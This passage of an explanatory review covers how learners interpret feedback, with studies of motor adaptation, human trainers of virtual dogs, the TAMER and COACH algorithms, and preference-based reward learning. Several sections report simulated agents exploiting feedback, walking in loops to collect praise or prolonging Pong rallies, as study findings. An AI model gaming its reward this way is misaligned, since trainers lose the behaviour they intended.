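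Ikegami and colleagues chose this task partly because many people fail to learn larger changes of direction from success alone. Holland, Codol and Galea found in 2018 that only two-thirds of people adapted to a gradual 25-degree shift, and Ikegami and colleagues saw similar failures in pilot tests at 15 degrees. The two signals may therefore have produced equal adaptation in Izawa and Shadmehr's experiment only because the shift was small.

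Success feedback has a clearer advantage once feedback stops. Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2015), in *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance*, trained 60 young adults on a 15-degree shift, then had them make 100 reaches with neither a cursor nor hit-or-miss feedback. People who had trained with a live cursor drifted back towards their old direction. Among people who had learned similar amounts, those who had trained with success feedback retained significantly more.

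However, when feedback shows the error may matter more than whether it does. When Ikegami and colleagues hid the cursor and gave only hit-or-miss feedback, six of the nine people in the live-cursor group missed the target on average. Only two of the ten in the endpoint group did, although they had also learned from the direction and size of their errors. This resembles the guidance hypothesis's prediction for live feedback, because people who can steer by the cursor don't need to plan the right reach in advance.

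Therrien and colleagues saw an extreme case in people with damage to the cerebellum, a brain region involved in error-based learning. With a live cursor, these patients reached the shifted target, but started closer to the old direction and curved towards the new one. As soon as the cursor disappeared, they went back to almost straight reaches. When they learned from success instead, they learned less but retained it.

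To explain why the patients learned less from success, Therrien and colleagues modelled a learner who knows which variations they tried on purpose but not which were accidental. After a hit, the learner shifts their aim by the deliberate variation, and after a miss they leave it unchanged. For example, if a learner aiming at 5 degrees deliberately tries 2 degrees further, and their hand accidentally adds another 3, the reach lands at 10 degrees. If it hits, they aim at 7 next time. When accidental variation is large, a reach can hit even though the deliberate variation was in the wrong direction, and the learner then shifts their aim the wrong way. The patients explored about as much as healthy people of their age, but their accidental variation was larger. Credit assignment can therefore be difficult even when the attempt is a single movement.

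Kunavar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations*, tested whether people could switch between countering a 30-degree shift to the left and one to the right. Three groups of eight learned both shifts, and an arrow before each reach showed which to expect. When the direction then changed at random, the live-cursor group made large errors at the start of each reach, while the hit-or-miss and endpoint groups coped easily. Because the endpoint group also coped, flexible switching was not unique to learning from success. The arrow also showed the hit-or-miss group the direction of the shift, which normal pass/fail feedback would not do.

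Outside such simple tasks, it may be harder to make people learn in just one way. In *Motor learning mechanisms are not modified by feedback manipulations* (Nardi, Faisal and Haar, 2025), 32 people played pool with a real table and cue while wearing a virtual-reality headset. When the ball's path suddenly rotated by five degrees, changing the visual feedback did not change how people learned. *Isolating error-based and reward-based learning in a real-world task via gradual perturbations* (2026) used a gradual rotation instead, and its results suggested that the feedback could then make people rely mainly on one kind of learning.

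### When the smallest error is not the most hits

In Izawa and Shadmehr's task, the aim that minimized error also hit the target most often, so participants didn't have to choose between reducing error and hitting the target. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues, 2017) separated the two goals by varying the shift from one reach to the next.

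In the clearer of the two experiments, 90 people each made 500 reaches towards a target 14 mm wide. For half of them, the cursor was 14 mm to the left of the hand on 60% of reaches, level with it on 20% and 14 mm to the right on 20%. For the other half, left and right were swapped. In the first group, the average shift (the mean) was 5.6 mm to the left and the most common shift (the mode) was 14 mm to the left.

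Suppose someone's hand always goes exactly where they aim:

| Aim | Where the cursor lands | Hits | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the target | 14 mm left (60%), centre (20%), 14 mm right (20%) | 20% | 157 mm² |
| 5.6 mm to the right | 8.4 mm left (60%), 5.6 mm right (20%), 19.6 mm right (20%) | 20% | 125 mm² |
| 14 mm to the right | Centre (60%), 14 mm right (20%), 28 mm right (20%) | 60% | 196 mm² |

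Squaring makes a 28 mm miss count four times as much as a 14 mm miss. The aim with the smallest squared error therefore avoids very large misses, even though it also misses on the most common shift. Pass/fail feedback counts all misses equally, so the best aim for hits cancels the most common shift and leaves large misses on the rest. People's hand movements vary, which brings the two aims closer together. Cashaback and colleagues calculated that the best aim was 5.4 mm for squared error and 10.7 mm for hits.

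The researchers told everyone to hit the target. Thirty people saw a dot where the cursor had passed the target, which showed their error. Another thirty got only success feedback, in which the target doubled in size, a pleasant sound played and they earned two Canadian cents. The last thirty got both kinds of feedback.

Over the last 400 reaches, people who saw only their errors aimed close to the 5.4 mm that minimised squared error. Those who got only success feedback aimed significantly further out, and their average did not differ significantly from the best aim for hits. People who got both signals aimed in the same place as those who saw only their errors. The sound and the money moved people's aim when they were the only feedback, but had no detectable effect when people could also see the dot.

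This result depends on how much people lost by following the error. For a person whose reaches vary by about 11 mm, the best aim for hits would be 10.7 mm. They would hit on about 35% of reaches at that aim and 33% at 5.4 mm, a difference worth about 20 cents over the whole experiment. People with steadier hands had more to gain from aiming for hits, but we can't tell from the experiment whether people would follow the error signal if it cost them a lot.

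Payment also made no difference in their other experiment, in which 30 people made 2,000 reaches each. Halfway through a reach, people saw the cursor as a clear dot, as a blurred cloud of dots, or not at all. When they could not see it, they corrected for the average shift of 10 mm instead of the most common shift, which was zero, and so kept missing. But they were eligible for payment only on reaches with a clear dot, where correcting for the shift they saw also helped them hit the target, so the payment gave them little reason to aim differently.

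### When error and reward work together

People sometimes pursue a reward even when they can see their errors. In experiments that Trommershäuser and colleagues published in 2003, people touched a screen showing a reward area that overlapped a penalty area. They could see where they had touched, and they learned to aim where they would earn the most. Cashaback and colleagues suggest that people could plan for the reward because its location was visible and fixed. In their own task, the displayed target did not always show where the hand had to go because of the shifts, and people probably adjusted without realising it.

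Even when people know exactly how they earn points, a score can be more useful than seeing the error. In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) asked 120 students to look at a bar with rewards on one half and penalties on the other. Both increased towards the middle, and penalties were twice as large as rewards. The best place to look was therefore on the reward side, at a distance from the middle that depended on how much the person's eye movements varied.

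After each eye movement, one group saw its score and another saw where its gaze had landed. The group that saw scores earned more, by about one standard deviation. In principle, both kinds of feedback contained much the same information, since each position on the bar had its own score. But people who saw a mark near the middle still had to judge which side it was on, which they could have read directly from a score. When feedback summarised the last 30 movements instead, Wolf and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two kinds. They did not test what happened after feedback stopped.

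Success can also change how strongly people respond to an error. In *Successful reinforcement history suppresses explicit and implicit error corrections*, Buggeln, Muscara and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people success feedback on either 20% or 80% of reaches that passed through a hidden zone. They then showed everyone a false cursor at a set distance from the target, regardless of how the hand had moved. People in the 20% group made larger corrections on their next reach. A learner who receives a lot of praise may therefore respond less to a correction.

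In another experiment, Buggeln and colleagues told 30 people to aim at the centre of the target and ignore the cursor. The participants still adjusted their reaches in response to the cursor, though less when success feedback accompanied the false error. Punishment did not reduce these adjustments. Detailed error feedback can change a person's behaviour even when the trainer has told them to ignore it.

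Rewards may affect more than the direction of the next correction. *Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation* (2026) compared ordinary reaching with a curling-like task in which people could not steer the cursor once it was moving. It reported that reinforcement affected the corrections people made during a movement, not their adjustments from one movement to the next.

### One unknown number and a known goal

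The main lesson for a trainer is that a detailed correction can override the stated goal when the two conflict. For example, a darts coach might want as many bullseyes as possible but report how far each dart lands from the centre. The player may then learn to avoid bad misses instead, even after being told that only bullseyes count. To prevent this, the coach could report only hits, or make sure that smaller errors lead to more hits.

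Cashaback and colleagues had to choose an unusual pattern of shifts to make the error and success signals disagree. With a constant shift, as in Izawa and Shadmehr's task, both signals lead to the same aim, so the disagreement doesn't mean that error feedback generally conveys intent badly. We also can't infer from these results how a robot or language model would resolve such a conflict, since its designer can decide how much weight each signal gets.

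Most of these experiments also used tasks that were easy to learn from success feedback. People usually had to find one number, such as an angle or a distance, and could learn it by trying slightly different reaches. A single pass/fail mark would be much harder to learn from in a task with 50 separate choices. The samples were also small, with 7 to 30 people per group in the main comparisons of error and success feedback.

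Above all, as in most of the motor-skill experiments, people knew the goal from the start, so feedback only had to help them achieve it. A computer also measured every reach and gave feedback by the same rule each time, which a human trainer cannot do.

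## Studies of how people give feedback

Human trainers have their own habits of giving feedback, which the learner has to infer. When a person presses "+1", they might mean it as a reward to accumulate, a sign that the action was correct, or encouragement because this attempt was better than the last. A learner that misinterprets even careful, honest feedback can learn something the trainer never wanted.

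### Praise as payment or as a message

A two-year-old whose parents give them sweets for using the toilet could conclude that the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that using it must be right because it pleased their parents. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked which kind of lesson people's rewards and punishments are suited to teach.

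They described two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as ordinary reward and tries to collect as much as possible over time:

Q(s, a) = feedback + γ × best total available from the next situation

An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the policy the trainer has in mind:

P(target policy | feedback) ∝ P(target policy) × P(feedback | target policy)

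Suppose this second learner thinks "go up" and "go right" are equally likely to be correct, and expects praise 90% of the time for a correct action and 10% of the time for a wrong one. If it goes up and receives praise, it becomes 90% sure that up is correct. If it goes up again and receives praise again, it becomes about 99% sure, and after that it can learn almost nothing from more praise.

If the task is a single action, such as pressing a lever, both learners learn the same behaviour. They differ when a task has several steps, because a trainer who praises every correct step may create the kind of loop described earlier, in which a robot earns more reward by walking back and forth than by reaching the door. A reward-maximising learner will exploit the loop, but an action-signalling learner has no reason to.

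Ho and colleagues tested whether people create such loops by having them train a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to walk from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right, taking two steps up and two steps right, without entering the four garden tiles. People responded to each step using a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

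In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single steps, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move. The researchers then checked whether a dog could profit from walking in circles. They asked each person what a dog would prefer, to avoid assuming how much praise makes up for a scolding. Of the 39, 25 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two rounds of praise than nothing at all. Judged by their own answers, 36 had created at least one profitable loop. One loop, which left the path, crossed the garden and returned to the start, earned an average of 1.20 on a scale where a shock counted as −1 and treats as +1.

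People might have meant treats as payment and praise as a message, so the researchers repeated the experiment with two new scales, one with only physical rewards and punishments, including biscuits and shocks, and one with only praise and scolding. Profitable loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of the 40 who used the verbal one.

But when the researchers grouped the original 39 people by their pattern of feedback, only 15 were marking actions as right or wrong. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house, and the remaining eight fell into smaller groups. A learner that takes every reward to mean "this was the correct action" would therefore misread many of these trainers, who apparently meant something closer to "you are allowed to be here".

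### Trainers who keep praising a learner that exploits them

People who judge isolated steps have no chance to notice a problem and fix it, so in the second set of experiments, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's improvement was pre-programmed, but people believed they were causing it. On the last day, the dog walked the long loop through the garden and still earned an average of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog first behaved perfectly for seven straight days. It then earned 0.19 for the loop, which was not significantly different from zero, but people still gave about 0.43 for each correct step along the path. Their feedback was less exploitable than before, but still not clearly safe for a reward-maximiser.

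The third set of experiments used learners that responded to feedback. In each of three versions, 180 people trained one of six algorithms for ten simulated days. Four of the algorithms maximised reward and two inferred the target policy. Depending on the version, the learner was a dog that sometimes tried random actions, a dog that never did, or a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

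People could teach all the learners to stay on the path, but had much more success teaching the action-signalling ones to finish the task. The reward-maximisers often walked up and down the path collecting praise. People did not respond by giving them less praise for the intermediate steps in any of the three versions. In the first version, people gave slightly more praise to the reward-maximisers that could plan ahead, which were best able to exploit it.

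The reward-maximisers could learn the task. In simulations of the first version, all six algorithms learned it from an artificial teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards. Human trainers could have used the same strategy, but mostly did not.

These results are strong evidence against treating a person's approval as a reward to add up. They are weaker evidence about how real children and dogs interpret praise, because every learner was simulated. The task was also designed so that marking actions sensibly would create loops. Ho and colleagues add that praise is probably not an arbitrary signal, because people would find it strange to use shocks for "correct" and biscuits for "wrong". The pleasantness of a reward may help make its message clear.

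The distinction also affects what happens when training ends. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. If the student writes this way only to earn praise, the habit should fade once the mentor stops reading their work. If they take the praise as information about good writing, they have a reason to continue. The example is an argument, not an experimental result, but it suggests that how a learner interprets the same feedback could affect whether they retain what they learned.

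### The same step after good and bad behaviour

The action-signalling learner assumes that a correct action is correct whatever the learner did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback fits this assumption. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

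Each person saw one of these behaviours twice. On the third run, every dog took the alright route, so everyone rated the same first step, using a slider from −50 to 50.

| Behaviour on the first two runs | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as the learner improves, but those trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness cannot easily explain why one group tended to reward the same step that the others tended to punish.

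This pattern resembles the advantage, which compares the return from an action with the return from what the learner currently does. Suppose the bad, alright and good first steps lead to returns of 2, 5 and 8. The alright step has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3 for a dog that normally takes the bad step, 0 for one that normally takes the alright step, and −3 for one that normally takes the good step.

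The ratings only approximately match an advantage, which would have been zero for the alright dogs and lowest for the good dogs. People instead rated the step at −18.3 for the alright dogs, and the difference between the alright and good groups was not significant. The experiment therefore shows that past behaviour can change the sign of feedback, but it doesn't show that people calculate advantages. Annoyance at seeing the same detour a third time may also have affected the ratings.

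Ho and colleagues' longer training experiment also suggests a mixture, because people's rewards declined steadily but remained clearly positive. If people were only marking actions as correct, their rewards should have stayed constant, and if they were giving exact advantages, rewards should have fallen to nearly zero after seven perfect days.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback that depends on the learner's current behavior is useful for teaching. A trainer can praise less as the learner adopts a good habit, which saves effort. The trainer can also give stronger feedback for larger improvements, which shows the learner what matters most. Finally, the trainer can praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later, so the learner always has a direction in which to improve. If the learner is designed to assume a fixed standard, however, the earlier praise and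 later punishment will contradict each other.

### TAMER and COACH

The algorithms TAMER and COACH both learn from a person's button presses but interpret them differently. TAMER treats the presses as samples of a fixed score for an action in a given situation. It fits a function that predicts this score, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. Because TAMER looks only one action ahead, the agent does not walk in circles to collect praise. TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered the action's later consequences.

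COACH treats a press as an estimate of the action's advantage. It does not predict feedback at all, but uses each press to change the policy directly:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy π, f is the feedback, and α controls the size of each change. The record e keeps track of which changes would make recent actions more likely, and λ determines how quickly older actions fade from it. In the version for robots, each cycle works as follows:

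1. The robot chooses an action according to its current policy and carries it out.
2. It adds up any presses that have just arrived to get f. Pressing twice therefore counts double.
3. It looks back a fixed number of steps to find the action that the trainer was probably reacting to.
4. It works out which change to θ would make that action more likely. It then fades the old record by λ and adds the new change.
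5. It moves θ in the recorded direction if f is positive and in the opposite direction if f is negative. If nobody pressed anything, f is zero and the policy stays the same.

Step 3 is necessary because people usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a press arrived about 6 to 24 actions late. They set the delay to 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds, and relied on the fading record to cover slower reactions. With λ = 0.95, an action 0.8 seconds before the press still received about 40% of the full weight. TAMER handles the delay by dividing each press among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before it.

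The robot's trainer could also choose how much behaviour to judge. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, so they affected mainly the last second or two and were close to action-level evaluations. With the +4 button, the trainer scored a long stretch of behaviour, because λ = 0.9999 left an action from a minute earlier with 83% of its weight.

The two interpretations lead to different mistakes. Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to stay still near a ball by pressing "+1" five times in quick succession, and TAMER learns a score of 5 for staying. The trainer then teaches the robot to drive forward near a cylinder, and TAMER learns a score of 3 for driving. When both objects are present, the robot correctly stays still, and the trainer rewards it with a single press. TAMER treats that press as a score of 1 for staying and lowers its estimate. If the estimate falls below 3, the robot drives forward,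 even though the trainer rewarded it for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues consistently produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot. With COACH, any positive press makes the action more likely.

The same robot learned all five target behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but neither of the two that combined behaviours it had learned separately. One of the researchers did all the training and knew how both algorithms worked, so the results show what an expert can achieve and may not hold for ordinary users.

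### When the trainer uses a different rule

COACH is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, only if the trainer's feedback has the right form. The advantage has this form because, under the standard policy-gradient theorem, subtracting the average value of a situation does not change the expected update. However, the trainer cannot see the policy and has to estimate it from what the robot does.

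In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined two other rules a trainer might follow. One is to reward only the immediate result of each action, and the other is to give 1 if the action matches the target policy and 0 otherwise. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under either rule, because it ignores how much the trainer discounts later results.

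Suppose going left earns 4 now and 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 now. Left is better only if the trainer values the later reward at more than 60% of an immediate one. The original COACH behaves as though later rewards always count in full. E-COACH, a variant by Shah and colleagues, gives less weight to feedback that arrives later in an attempt. They prove that it converges under all three rules, though in general it is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum or a saddle point, where learning can stall.

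Correct-or-incorrect marks can still lead to loops, because the proof for them assumes that a learner following the target policy keeps earning marks forever. If the task ends at the goal, the marks end too. With a discount factor of 0.9, four correct steps to the dog's house earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4. Stepping forward and back indefinitely earns 1 on every other step, which totals about 5.3. To prevent this, the trainer would have to keep rewarding the dog for staying in the house, or the learner would have to stop adding up the marks.

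Advantages are safer than correct-or-incorrect marks because the actions a policy takes have an average advantage of zero. If COACH credits an early action with approval that arrives later, the extra credit averages out. With correct-or-incorrect marks, it need not. The dog-training experiments suggest that people give feedback somewhere between the two, which is a problem for any algorithm that expects exact advantages.

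### What people judge when they compare clips

A comparison avoids the question of what "+1" means, but the learner still has to know what the trainer was comparing. They might prefer the clip that collected more reward, or the one that fell less far short of the best possible behaviour, its regret. As the theory section explained, Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that regret predicted people's choices better. Without chance events, it can be written as:

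regret = value of the starting situation − (reward collected + value of the final situation)

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and two robots each start six steps from the goal. After two steps, one is four steps away and the other is eight steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so a trainer who looks only at total reward should have no preference. But the first robot's regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the second's is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. A trainer who judges by regret will prefer the first robot, as most people probably would.

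The researchers tested this with a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Ordinary road cost $1 per square and brick cost $2. People learned these values by reading instructions and driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell". Removing people who had apparently misunderstood the task left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

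Even with the difference in collected reward between two clips held constant, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more. The regret model had an average log loss, a measure of prediction error, of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Regret therefore described people's choices better than total reward did, but left most of the variation unexplained. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to identify from most positions.

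With small sets of judgements, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the total-reward model. With large sets, both models did well. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the total-reward model's performance. Without that batch, the total-reward model led to driving worse than choosing actions at random.

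The difference between the models is clearer when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe corridor is worth 0, while a shortcut gains 11 half the time and loses 10 half the time. The shortcut is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the gain were 9, it would be worth −0.5 and the corridor would be better. In both cases, a trainer who judges outcomes without making mistakes will rank a lucky shortcut first, the corridor second and an unlucky shortcut last, so the agent cannot learn from their choices which route is better. A trainer who judges decisions will prefer the shortcut when the gain is 11, even if it was unlucky, and the corridor when the gain is 9, even if the shortcut was lucky.

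### When the learner assumes the wrong standard

Most methods for learning from comparisons assume that people judge total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a method learns from a trainer who judges by regret. The method assigns numbers to individual actions so that their sums explain the trainer's choices. Because regret is a sum of lost advantages, these numbers approximate each action's advantage relative to the best possible policy. The best action in every situation should get 0, and all others should get less.

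If these numbers are exact, the mistake does little harm, because a learner can safely add up advantages measured against a fixed policy. The learner may even improve faster than it would from the true reward, because each number already reflects an action's long-term consequences.

With limited data, however, the learner may estimate the best action at 0.1 instead of 0. A loop of two such actions then earns 0.2 each time round, so the learner can keep raising its total by never finishing. If it estimates the best action at −0.1, every extra step lowers its total, which favors finishing even in a task where it should carry on. Comparisons can therefore lead to the same circling as step-by-step praise, even though the trainer never rewarded individual steps.

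Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated training runs on 90 small grids. They compared adding up the estimated advantages with taking the action with the highest estimate. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the most profitable loop correctly predicted which would do better. The effect may be uncommon in small grids, but the researchers warn that the mistake often introduces an arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing.

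One suggestion is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for every extra step. This moved the estimated advantages of the best actions closer to zero, though not all the way. If the designer is confident that people judge by regret, taking the action with the highest estimated advantage is simpler and avoids the problem.

That solution still teaches the learner how to act in the environment where it was taught, but not necessarily what the trainer's goal is. In the shortcut example, a trainer who judges decisions would give lucky and unlucky runs the same feedback. A learner that mistakes this feedback for a judgement of outcomes will conclude that losing 10 is as good as gaining 11. It will still choose the shortcut correctly while the odds stay the same, but if the odds of losing rise to 90%, it will have no reason to change its behaviour.

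One alternative is to change how people compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of bringing people's judgements closer to the model the learner assumes. The first, showing people the information they need to apply the model, requires knowing the true reward in advance, so it served only as a proof of concept. The second was training people to follow a particular model, and the third was changing the wording of the question. The new wording also helped, but its effect was significant only for some combinations of model and setting. A designer who asks "which clip is better?" without further explanation therefore leaves it partly to each person to decide what "better" means.

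### Reliability and effort

The dog-training results give one reason to doubt ratings. The same step received an average rating of 9.8 or −18.3 depending on what the trainer had just seen, a difference of 28 points on a 100-point scale. A learner that treats these ratings as absolute scores will attribute a change in the trainer's reference point to a difference between actions. A comparison at least records which two attempts the trainer saw.

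A more detailed scale does not necessarily produce more detailed feedback either. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, people gave feedback on a continuous slider, but 79% of their responses were almost exactly on one of its five labelled points.

Even so, comparisons are not always more reliable than ratings. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked people to judge machine translations with either five-point ratings or pairwise choices. The two methods were about equally reliable, both between people and when the same person judged an item again. Reliability was highest for ratings adjusted for each person's average and spread, so that a strict rater's 3 could count as much as a generous rater's 4.

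Ratings were also easier for a reward model to learn from. A model trained on ratings of just 800 translations improved the translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. Adjusting for how each person uses the scale requires enough ratings from that person. The adjustment also cannot correct for a standard that shifts during training, as happened with the virtual dogs. Translations may suit ratings better because each sentence can be judged separately against a fixed source text.

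Giving more informative feedback can take little extra effort, as it did when Whitfill and Slocum asked people to value an improvement instead of just choosing the better answer. Much of the work is presumably reading the two answers, which people have to do in either case. The difference in effort may be larger for a robot's trainer, who can rate one attempt after watching it but must watch a second to compare them.

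### Saying what to do or what matters

Trainers can also use words to convey a target behaviour or a goal more directly. *How to Talk So AI Will Learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which give information about the policy, from descriptions, which give information about the reward. "Take the left corridor" is an instruction, and "wet floors are bad" is a description.

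Whether an instruction or a description is better depends on how long the learner will have to act alone. Suppose a robot faces a new set of routes every day, where the best route is worth 8 and a random one is worth 5 on average. An instruction that names today's best route lets the robot earn 8 today but doesn't help it tomorrow. A description of one thing the trainer cares about may not identify the best route on any given day, but it might raise the robot's average to 6.5 across all days.

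| Days alone | Total after an instruction | Total after a description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 28 | 32.5 |

Sumers and colleagues modeled a speaker who chooses whichever statement will help the learner most. In their model, instructions work better when the learner has little autonomy, and descriptions work better when it will face many new situations on its own. The model also predicted what people chose to say in an experiment.

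People's choice of words can therefore reveal more than the words' literal meaning. If a trainer knows the robot will work alone for a month and mentions only wet floors, the robot can infer that wet floors probably matter more than what the trainer left out. The researchers built a listener that reasons this way about why a speaker chose a particular statement, and it recovered the reward functions people were trying to convey. Like the action-signalling learner, it depends on a correct model of the trainer. If the trainer mentioned wet floors only because they had just slipped on one, the robot would overestimate how much wet floors matter.

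## Experiments with simulated and robotic agents

Simulated trainers let researchers easily check how much of the trainer's intent the learner picked up, which is hard with human trainers because researchers rarely know exactly what each person wanted. The experimenter writes a reward function, hides it from the learner, and has a program use it to generate corrections, scores or comparisons. The program can produce thousands of messages of each type about the same attempts, and the experimenter then uses the hidden reward to measure how well the learner behaves. But the experimenter also has to invent the trainer's mistakes, so a result about which type of feedback is most reliable may only reflect how the experimenter chose to add errors.

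### Clips, single frames and scores

Much of the later work on comparisons builds on an experiment by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which used both real and simulated trainers. An agent controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari video game without seeing its score. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent practised, using reinforcement learning to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
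2. The system picked pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long, and asked the trainer which was better. The trainer could also call them equal or impossible to compare.
3. The system fitted a reward model to all the answers so far, applying the Bradley–Terry model to the sum of the predicted rewards in each clip.

The fitting also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers changed the tasks so that only the feedback could reveal the goal. In some robot tasks, an attempt normally ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters, so they removed these endings.

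On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison, so each task required between half an hour and five hours of their time.

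Human answers were usually slightly less useful than a simulated trainer's. One exception was the racing game Enduro, where people tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained by a comparable method on the game's own score. This fits Knox and colleagues' later finding that people credit a clip for improving the learner's position.

In further tests with simulated trainers, Christiano and colleagues had the trainer compare single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks. The agents did much worse, and the researchers estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to catch up. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. People needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, but for longer clips the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers therefore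 chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

This finding is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' result that comparisons of single steps reveal the most about the reward, because that result assumes unlimited comparisons. With only 700 comparisons, the information from each one matters more, and comparing two clips gives some information about many moments rather than just the two shown in a pair of frames. The best clip length therefore depends on how many judgements the trainer can make and how long each one takes.

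The other test used the same clips but changed the form of the feedback. The simulated trainer gave each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict it. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though exact scores contain all the information in a comparison. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards varied a lot in size, which made the scores hard to fit. In the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither form was consistently better. The advantage on the robot tasks therefore probably came from how the learner used the scores, and rescaling them better might have reduced it. The researchers preferred comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, but they did not test this in a controlled experiment.

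The timing of the feedback also mattered. If the trainer judged only clips from the start of practice, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so its rallies were extremely long. As with DAgger, the feedback had to cover situations that the learner reached later in training.

### Six types of feedback on the same tasks

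*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compared two forms of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compared six, all from simulated trainers.

| Feedback | What the simulated trainer did | Behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted a segment's total reward into one of ten equal bands | Up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | Chose the segment with the higher total | Two segments of up to 50 steps |
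| Correction | Had an expert agent redo the segment from the same start, and preferred the new version | Two segments of up to 50 steps |
| Demonstration | Preferred an expert's segment to random behaviour | Two segments of up to 50 steps |
| Description | Gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | One averaged step |
| Descriptive preference | Chose the better of two such groups | Two averaged steps |

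In six of the ten environments, a simulated body had to walk, run or swim. In another, a robot arm had to sweep an object into place, and the remaining three were driving tasks. For each type of feedback, the researchers generated 10,000 segments or groups from agents at different stages of training. They fitted a reward model to this data, trained a new agent on the model's predictions, and repeated the process with five separate datasets.

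Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In three environments, agents trained on some types of feedback matched the experts. In others, including the swimming task and one with a four-legged robot, the agents trained on feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

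The success of descriptions is hard to turn into advice for a human trainer. The simulated trainer gave nearly exact rewards for 10,000 small groups of situations and actions, which would be daunting for a person. Descriptions also covered the shortest stretch of behaviour, so their advantage may have come from their granularity as well as their form.

The corrections were also unusual in that the expert redid a whole segment, so the experiment did not test corrections of single actions. They used the same expert behaviour as the demonstrations. The only difference was that the reward model compared corrections with the learner's own attempt and demonstrations with random behaviour.

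With fewer messages, comparisons held up better than ratings and descriptions. But the researchers calculated the rating bands and the groups from the full dataset before removing messages, so they warn that the test may not show what would happen if a trainer had given only a few ratings or descriptions from the start. In Larian and colleagues' grid worlds, by contrast, demonstrations had the advantage at small budgets.

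The effect of noise in the feedback varied by feedback type and environment. In two environments the researchers examined closely, noise reduced the accuracy of reward models fitted to ratings and comparisons more than those fitted to descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agent's behaviour, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from overfitting to tiny differences.

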